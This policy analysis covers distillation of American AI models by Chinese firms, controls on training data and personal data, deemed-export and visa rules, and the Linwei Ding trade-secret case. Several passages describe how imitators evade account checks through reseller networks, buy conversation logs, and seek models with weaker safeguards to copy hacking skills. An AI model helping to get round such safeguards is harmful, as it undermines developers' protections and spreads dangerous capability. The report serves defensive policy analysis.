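The text is most useful when it includes the reasoning the teacher writes out before it answers, because the student then learns the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Anthropic's model Claude in this way.

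By a rough estimate, training a student model on another model's answers takes little computing power. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, between Alibaba and Claude over three months. If each reply averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, that is about 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use, so a student that uses 50 billion weights at a time would need 6 × 50 billion × 300 billion = 9 × 10²² operations. About 90 H100s could do that in a month. The abandoned US control on weights applied only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, over a thousand times as many.

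But the student model must already have had a lot of training. Training the same student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text would take 50 times as much computing, or about 4,300 H100s for a month, not counting failed experiments. An imitator can skip this step by starting from a free open model, but a company that wants to compete with the leaders usually builds its own.

### The September 2026 advisory

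On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, AA26-251A, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic published its own counts the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

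| Company | Models it copied, according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | 13 million, reported in February 2026 |
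| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | None published |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name. According to Just Security, OpenAI had told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees were getting around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, account records and, in some cases, details that matched the public profiles of a company's senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining its competitors. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.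 The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, before most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek came out, so those later models can have contributed only to updates.

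### How much ability does the student gain?

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller open models on 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and a student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent. The same starting model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 percent, so the gain depends heavily on the student.

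A very small set of answers can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The student solved 8 of the 30 problems in the same competition before training and 15 after, or 17 when made to reason for longer. The Gemini model solved 18.

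In both experiments the student came close to matching its teacher, but the problems were short and had answers that are easy to check. Skill at long programming jobs and scientific research may transfer less well. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that its own distillation research produced "significant uplift" in programming and other agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, and Anthropic also found that a student can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either.

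In April, a White House memorandum said that copying does not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The same week, Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but that several other factors, including real innovation, are at least as important. Her view fits the experiments better than the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. Even a successful student model needs a strong starting model, and DeepSeek's researchers expected that surpassing the teacher model would take more training of their own.

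**Kimi K3.** The dispute over Moonshot's K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure how much distillation contributed to a model. On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 to build K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

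The reply is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from customers on June 12, so people must have been using it before then, and July 1 was probably when it returned. An imitator can also add copied answers at the end of training, which takes far less time than building a model. But the evidence for the accusation is thin too, as researchers complained in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. The agencies repeated the charge in September, but Anthropic's report that month describes Moonshot mainly copying Opus, an older line of models. Even if Moonshot copied Claude heavily, its own work could still account for most of K3's performance.

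Anthropic was only partly right when it argued in February that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for export controls. The imitator does need its own chips to build the starting model, train it further and serve customers, and chip controls still limit that work. But the teacher's answers come from chips that the American developer owns or rents, so the imitator in effect uses computing power that it may not be allowed to buy. Chip controls do little to stop a company that already has a good model from improving it with copied answers.

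### The barriers and who pays for them

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies reach it through resellers that run large networks of accounts under false identities. Anthropic therefore has to work out who is behind an account. A developer can make copying harder by checking customers' identities, limiting their use, looking for suspicious patterns in their requests, or hiding the model's reasoning so that its answers are less useful for training another model. Anthropic combines several of these methods and calls the result a layered defense.

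The layers reinforce each other against an imitator that questions the model directly, because it has to open accounts, avoid detection and still get useful text. They are much less effective against an imitator that buys the answers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it did not need an account that could pass the checks.

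Limits on how much each account can use a model are also hard to set. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts, not many more than the 20,000 that Anthropic once found in a single reseller's network. The same limit would also stop many programmers who use Claude as an agent, since one task can take dozens of requests.

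Detection has a similar problem because imitators are rare among ordinary customers. If 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to imitators, a detector that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 95 imitators and 999 ordinary customers. More than nine in ten of the flagged accounts would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but any detector of something rare has this problem unless its false-positive rate is extremely low.

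Measures against copying can also harm honest customers. Anthropic can ask flagged customers for proof of identity and ban accounts that fail to provide it, so honest customers lose some time and privacy. The agencies also recommend giving suspected imitators slightly worse answers without telling them, because an imitator who noticed would switch accounts. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Hiding the model's reasoning affects all users, who lose a way to check how it reached its answer.

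These barriers can protect a particular model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The weakest-link view fits this case closely, because several developers sell models good enough to learn from and an imitator can choose the least protected. One company's improvements therefore partly push the copying onto its competitors. The agencies want developers to share information about suspicious accounts, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who would organize this or how the law would protect companies that took part.

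Public accusations have not obviously slowed the copying. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told senators in June that Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges Anthropic later reported for May to July came after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace or Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic.

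Uren doubts that the United States can stop the practice, but Congress could at least discourage it. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign companies that extract features of closed American models and to punish them, including with sanctions. Unlike account checks, sanctions would apply however a company got the answers, though the government would still have to prove who had copied what.

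### When a control can't tell users apart

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

Anthropic probably had no quick way to comply more narrowly. An account may show a name, a payment card and a location, but none of these proves citizenship. A Canadian engineer's account in Ohio looks much like an American's, and a business customer may connect thousands of employees through one account. Checking all of them would have taken far longer than shutting the models off, and any mistake could have broken the law.

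The withdrawal seems to have lasted less than three weeks, if Fable 5 returned on July 1. During that time, the order shut out every customer of the two models, and so every imitator too. Ordinary barriers against distillation, by contrast, let most customers in and miss some imitators.

The order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Alibaba was copying Opus 4.6 and 4.7, in the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, and could continue while the order was in force. The order was based on rules about military users, so stopping distillation may not have been its purpose. To stop distillation this way, orders would have to cover every model worth copying from every American developer. Even then, imitators would keep the answers they had already collected.

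## What do controls on data add?

The answers that imitators collect from models like Claude are one kind of data. Other kinds are personal records and the text and code that language models learn from, most of which is public. Developers also buy private, expensive material made specially for training, such as experts' worked answers and practice tasks. American companies can legally sell this material to Chinese developers.

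### Personal records

The main US control on data is the Justice Department's Data Security Program (28 CFR Part 202), in force since April 2025. Duties to audit and report followed that October, according to the department's *Data Security* page. *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at the university CU Anschutz, lists six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule also covers companies and people with close enough ties to those countries.

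The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) separates prohibited transactions from restricted ones. An American company may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to a Chinese buyer, or give a Chinese party access to bulk genetic data or the human samples it comes from. If it sells bulk data to a foreign buyer outside the six countries of concern, which include China, the contract must forbid resale to those countries. Hiring a Chinese contractor, employing someone covered by the rule or taking Chinese investment is restricted, which means the company may go ahead if it meets federal security requirements that prevent the other party from accessing the data.

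The rule applies to "bulk" data, which readregs, an unofficial copy of the regulation, defines by the amount that changes hands over 12 months.

| Kind of data | Bulk means more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 Americans |
| Other detailed biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 Americans |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 Americans |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
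| Health records | 10,000 Americans |
| Financial records | 10,000 Americans |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 Americans |

The rule covers datasets even when names have been removed. But the Justice Department only adds up transactions between the same seller and buyer, so a Chinese company could in principle get 9,000 people's health records from each of ten American brokers without reaching the threshold. Deliberate evasion is illegal, and the *Data security program cheat sheet* puts the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

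The stated reasons mostly concern spying. FTI Consulting's *The DOJ's Data Security Program* (2025) quotes the department's concern that foreign adversaries use commercial dealings "to commit espionage and economic espionage". Location records can show where a soldier sleeps, and financial records can show which official is in debt. Executive Order 14117, which the program carries out, also warns that hostile governments can use AI to analyze bulk records and can use the records to improve their AI.

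The second of those concerns has little to do with general-purpose models. A developer doesn't need thousands of Americans' bank records to train a chatbot or a programming agent, and the regulation doesn't cover most of the data the developer does need. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, including trade secrets, and data lawfully available on open websites. The program may slow a Chinese company trying to build a medical model for American patients, but it adds no barrier to building a general-purpose model. It is better judged as a privacy and counterintelligence measure.

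### Public text and code

The United States can't withhold text and code that are already on the public internet. The nonprofit Common Crawl has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download the copies. In 2024 the company Hugging Face filtered them into FineWeb, a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as much as Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. FineWeb is 44 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives.

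Chinese developers have shown that data on that scale is easy to carry abroad. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes engineers who flew to Malaysia with drives full of training data, plugged them into rented servers, and flew home with the finished model. The preparations took eight weeks or more, mostly because it was hard to change anything once the drives had left China.

The law also limits controls on data. BIS's export controls do not cover published information. The Data Security Program is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and an amendment to that act bars direct regulation of "informational materials", such as books and films.

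Website owners can block the programs that collect their pages, or charge for access. But they have commercial reasons to do this to every AI company, so American developers lose the text too. A block imposed today also would not remove the copies that Chinese developers already hold.

### Made-to-order training material

Public text is no longer enough to train a leading model. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes American companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, that make specialized training data to order for developers. These companies recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write example answers, explain their reasoning and grade a model's output.

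They also build practice tasks, known as reinforcement-learning environments. One might be a working imitation of an accounting program, with messy invoices and an instruction to find the duplicates. The model tries the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. With a good environment, a model can learn a skill that few people have written down.

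*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that leading American developers were each spending roughly $1 billion a year on this kind of work by September 2025. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. That averages $83 million each, about a twelfth of a leading American developer's total spending on this work. The Chinese figure covers all kinds of data services, and nobody has published a separate one for practice environments.

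The estimate of $500 million in Chinese sales is also hard to reconcile with what individual suppliers report. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion in June. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that, according to Mercor's chief executive, Chinese clients bring in less than 1 percent of revenue, which would be under $20 million a year. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China* (2026) reports that another American supplier got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from China. If 2 percent were typical, American suppliers would need combined revenue of $25 billion to reach $500 million in Chinese sales. Either some suppliers depend on China far more than these two, or the estimate is too high.

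No US rule targets these sales. Practice invoices contain no real person's records, so the Data Security Program doesn't cover them, and they aren't on BIS's control list either. Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Politicians have started to object. Representative Michael McCaul warned suppliers in August that they must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. In November two House committees recommended that Congress examine the sales, according to *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a statement on behalf of Scale AI. Scale says it turns away Chinese developers, but argues that one company's refusal is not enough because the supply chain is "only as strong as its weakest link".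 Scale has an interest in a ban, which would cost it nothing and hurt its competitors. But it is right that its own refusal is not enough, because a Chinese developer it turns away can go to another American supplier the same day.

### The Mercor breach

A rival can also steal training material, and a supplier is a tempting target because it works for several developers at once. One such supplier, Mercor, has customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 hackers put malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI services, and used it to get into Mercor's systems. A group called Lapsus$ claimed the attack, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026).

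The hackers reportedly took four terabytes of data. *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) lists source code, database records, internal messages, and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, and says some of this material appeared on a leak site. Mercor confirmed a breach, but *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that the breach "may have exposed" company and user data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, and suggests that the hackers may have obtained details of how leading developers train their models.

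The breach probably exposed some training material, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it included a developer's complete datasets or that a rival trained on them. The instructions to contractors could be as valuable as the data, because they show what a developer thinks its model does badly and how the developer tells good answers from poor ones. Neither the developers' precautions around their own weights nor a ban on selling data to China would have protected this information.

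### Would a ban on sales slow Chinese developers?

Dagher proposes that the Justice Department extend the Data Security Program to "covered AI development services". The rule would bar American suppliers from making custom training material for listed developers, but it would not cover free public datasets. It would regulate a service rather than information itself, which is meant to avoid conflict with the First Amendment and the protection for informational materials.

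He expects such a rule to be easier to enforce than limits on who may use a model, because a data supplier has a handful of well-known customers while an AI company has millions. The supplier also works closely with each customer on what to make, so a front company would probably be easier to spot than one using a cloud account. The emergency powers act also offers informants rewards of 10 to 30 percent, and a few firms in the industry each employ tens of thousands of contractors who could report violations.

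The harder problem is that Chinese developers can buy data elsewhere. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) found that the American and Chinese AI industries already rely largely on separate networks of data workers. Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the business, increasingly serves Chinese developers, according to Palazzolo. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance that pay Chinese teachers, engineers and lawyers 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) a task. In June, China's National Data Administration called for more experts to do this work.

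Chinese specialist suppliers are growing quickly as well. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that one of them, UniPat, was less than a year old when it entered talks in September to raise about $300 million, and that the Chinese boom began six months to a year after the American one. A record of someone using software sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. At those prices, the $500 million that Chinese developers reportedly spend in the United States would buy between 1.1 and 3.4 million records in China. But developers have found some of the Chinese data to be a mess and blacklisted the suppliers. Chinese experts may also be a poor substitute where a task depends on American law or how an English-speaking office works.

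Developers can also get training data by copying answers from a rival's model, which is called distillation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 0.9 chance of getting good enough data from American suppliers, 0.8 from Chinese suppliers and 0.7 from distillation. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.994. A ban on American sales lowers it only to 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, a drop of about 0.05. If American developers had already stopped distillation, the same ban would lower the chance from 0.98 to 0.80, a drop of 0.18, which is more than three times as large. Effective barriers to distillation don't exist yet.

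A calculation that counts only whether a developer gets a model probably understates the effect of data controls, since a developer with slightly worse practice tasks still gets a model, but a slightly worse or later one. Dagher says that data will never be fully contained and argues only for raising China's costs. A ban looks reasonable for that modest aim, and it would cost suppliers like Mercor little if their Chinese sales are as small as they say. But a well-funded developer of general models can nearly always get past data controls, and a rival running a stolen model doesn't need the data at all.

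### Biology and defense

Data can be a barrier when the useful records are unpublished and come from laboratories or military equipment. Evo 2, a model released in 2025, learns from genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing dangerous ones, and it performed poorly on those viruses. But many of the missing sequences are in public databases and Evo 2's weights are free to download, so someone with the right skills could train it further on them. Withholding works better for unpublished measurements, such as which mutations help a virus spread, because a rival would have to repeat the experiments.

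The Data Security Program does more for biological models than for general ones. It prohibits transactions that give access to bulk human genetic data, and its threshold of 100 people is low enough to cover an ordinary medical study. A Chinese developer could still use the genomes of Chinese patients, so the program would reduce the variety of its data more than the quantity. The program does not cover the genomes of viruses or bacteria, which matter more for biological weapons.

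In defense, older laws already control much of the data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict technical data about weapons, and BIS's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Secrecy laws protect the most sensitive material. Just Security warns that leading models can probably generate some of this controlled technical information themselves, which makes withholding the original documents less useful. But a model trained only on public sources can't supply recordings of a particular submarine's sound or a new aircraft's radar signature. A rival that wants to train a system to recognize that submarine or aircraft has to steal the recordings or make its own.

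## Can the law keep AI know-how from moving with people?

A rival that can't buy training data or steal weights may be able to hire someone who knows how to make them. The United States has three main legal tools against this. Deemed-export rules limit what foreign employees may learn, visa screening limits who may enter the country, and trade-secret law punishes people who take an employer's confidential information.

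### Deemed exports

Whether an employer needs a license depends on both the information and the person receiving it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 15 CFR 734.13 covers the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. "Technology" means the information someone needs to develop, make or use an item on BIS's control list. The rule doesn't cover the release of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An employer may therefore let a foreign employee run a controlled program without a license but may need one to let them read its source code.

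If the information is controlled, the employer has to check whether it would need a license to send it to the employee's country. That means the employee's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the regulation as republished on the trade-rules site CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* give the example of an Indian who becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship. The bureau would treat releasing the information to that person as an export to Britain. Likewise, an engineer from China who becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

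The rule covers students, visiting researchers and temporary workers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it exempts US citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and people with protected status, such as refugees. It also exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Whether the rule applies does not depend on where someone trained, where their family lives or whom they hope to work for next.

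Very little AI know-how is controlled technology. BIS lists the technology for designing and making advanced chips, and for the computers that contain them. It does not list methods of training a general-purpose language model, such as how to mix the data or keep a run on 50,000 chips from failing. The abandoned control on weights didn't cover them either. A developer can therefore teach a Chinese employee its most valuable training methods without a license.

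BIS has even relaxed the rule for chips. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS had let companies release certain technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, a law firm's summary, dates this exclusion to October 7, 2022, the day BIS introduced its first AI chip controls. Unless BIS has since ended the exclusion, a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa can learn how to design a chip that no one may sell to China without a license. The inspector general also checked 76 of the 17,801 licenses for exports to China that BIS approved over five years and found none that broke the rules. BIS seems to apply its rules carefully, but those rules do not cover most of what an AI engineer knows.

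The average export license took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a trade group's survey that cites BIS figures. BIS also processed nearly 20 percent fewer applications. At that pace, a new employee who needs a license would spend two months unable to work on the controlled part of a project.

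The maximum penalty for a deliberate violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* puts civil and criminal penalties in 2025 at about $324 million. Cadence Design Systems alone agreed to pay more than $140 million that year for selling chip-design software to a Chinese military university, which was an ordinary export. The $324 million total, like the 62 days, covers every kind of export, so neither figure shows how often BIS catches an unlicensed conversation between colleagues.

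Using a model is also different from learning how to build one. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the US government sent Anthropic a special order in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models.

### Visa screening

The main visa rule aimed at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student (F) or exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research if they have certain ties to an organization that "implements or supports" China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Those ties include funding, employment, study and research, according to the University of Massachusetts (2020). The proclamation doesn't apply to undergraduates or to people on work visas.

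The government has never published a full list of the organizations. Law and Border, an immigration law firm, criticizes the proclamation as vague and overly broad, and reports that the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under it by the fall of 2020. Consular officers then refused 1,964 visas in 2021, according to a Forbes count cited by The PIE News. Researchers at Georgetown University had estimated that the rule could block more, 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, or about a fifth of new Chinese enrollments in American graduate programs in science and technology (Zhu, 2021, *Students hit out at US visa refusals*). Some students may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and the pandemic had also disrupted applications.

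The second Trump administration has changed direction on student visas more than once. In late May 2025 it suspended new student visa interviews, and a day later Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of students in "critical fields", according to The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas*. GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, put the number of Chinese students in the country at nearly 280,000. By August, Trump was saying the United States would welcome 600,000.

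The administration did tighten the visa process for everyone, ending most interview waivers and proposing a four-year cap on student visas. Caixin Global's *Tighter Visa Scrutiny Drives Chinese STEM Students to Give Up* (2025) reports that consular officers refused 41 percent of applications for F-1 student visas in 2024, and that the number of Chinese students had fallen by nearly 100,000 since 2020. The refusal rate covers applicants of all nationalities, and most refusals were for ordinary reasons, such as doubts about whether the applicant would go home, so it is a poor measure of how strictly the United States screens for technology theft.

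In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers. The fee was initially set to last a year and applied mainly to workers who were still abroad, whatever their nationality or field. A leading AI company could easily pay it for a researcher who earns several million dollars a year, but a university laboratory usually couldn't. The fee was poorly targeted as a security measure, because the companies with the most know-how to lose could most easily keep hiring.

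Screening's deeper problem is that it takes place before the person knows anything worth stealing. A consular officer can see an applicant's school, funder and field of study. *Students hit out at US visa refusals*, in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, describes a student who lost a visa for having attended a high school affiliated with a blacklisted university. The story comes from a student chat group and may not be typical, but it shows the kind of evidence available about someone in their early twenties.

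No visa officer could have predicted the best-known AI theft case. Linwei Ding, the engineer in that case, moved from China to California at 23 for a master's degree, then worked for two American chip-design companies and later for Google. Prosecutors say he first took Google's secrets about 12 years after finishing college, when a Chinese startup was trying to hire him.

### The Linwei Ding case

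Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that links thousands of chips into one AI supercomputer. He took constant notes. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that covered his trial, he would copy text or screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes program on his work laptop. On May 21, 2022, he turned 129 of these notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google account. At the time, he was talking to Rongshu, a Beijing startup. In June it offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

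The Google engineer kept uploading files for about a year. He took no model weights, but the files came to more than 14,000 pages, and the government considered 2,425 of those pages to contain trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they described Google's own AI chips, its systems based on Nvidia-style graphics chips, the software that divides work among thousands of chips, and a custom network card.

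In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, while still on Google's payroll. At an event for investors in Beijing that November, one of his slides said that his team had developed Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it". To hide his absence from California, he had asked an intern to swipe his badge at the office.

Google missed several chances to catch Ding. Its monitoring software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so wrongly flagging even one in 10,000 would have produced 600 false alarms daily. Ding had also pasted documents into notes, which removed the labels that the software looked for. In early December 2023, the company noticed 66 of his uploads. An investigator called him in China, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and closed the case. Ding copied the secrets to his own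 computer later that month, apparently after signing.

Google learned the truth in late December, when an outsider told it about the Beijing presentation. The company cut off his access within about an hour and called in the FBI, which searched his house on January 6, 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

| Event | Date | Time since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first inquiry | December 8, 2023 | 18 months |
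| Outside tip | Late December 2023 | 19 months |
| First indictment | March 2024 | 21 months |
| Guilty verdict | January 29, 2026 | 3 years, 8 months |
| Sentence | September 1, 2026 | 4 years, 3 months |

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, then later raised this to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires only that someone knowingly took valuable secrets for another party's benefit, while economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

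After an 11-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. In August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the government had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

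Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervision and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in the legal news service MLex, reports $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

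It is unclear whether China gained anything from the theft. The prosecution argued that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. A defense expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue. The government offered no evidence that Ding had passed them on or opened them after uploading them. In a sentencing memorandum summarized by MLex (2026), his lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never used them to build a product.

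A three-person startup's failure is weak evidence that the documents were worthless, because Huawei's engineers could have done far more with them. Even so, the case that has become the standard example of AI espionage shows a large theft but no known transfer.

None of the other tools would have stopped Ding. He was close to getting a green card in 2020 and had one by his trial, so the deemed-export rule probably didn't apply to him when he took the files. The rules on ordinary exports do cover green card holders who send controlled technology to China, but the government never charged him with breaking them.

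### What a prosecution can't recover

Prosecutors act after the know-how has been taken. In Ding's case they recovered his devices and kept him in the country, but mostly by luck, because an outsider tipped off Google about a week before his flight. If he had left on schedule, he would have been beyond the reach of an American court. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that the material is gone whichever law applies.

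The government can still punish companies abroad through sanctions, which don't require a conviction or an extradition. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (the startup program that had invested in it) and three related firms, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions may make Chinese investors more careful about founders who advertise an American employer's technology, though founders could respond by no longer advertising it.

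Other recent cases have also ended in light sentences or are still open. An Israeli working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip-design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. In February 2026, prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing processor secrets from Google and other companies and moving some of those secrets to Iran. Prosecutors allege the group photographed computer screens, which leaves no upload for an employer to detect.

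AI companies mostly sue over people who move to American competitors. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly copying files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. Scale AI sued Mercor the next month over documents a former employee allegedly took.

The order against Li comes about as close as a court can to controlling what someone remembers. In principle, a specific secret remains a secret even if an employee has memorized it. But general skill and experience belong to the employee, and the two are hard to separate. Ding made his own distinction in a message to Rongshu's chairman, who had asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. He replied that the documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

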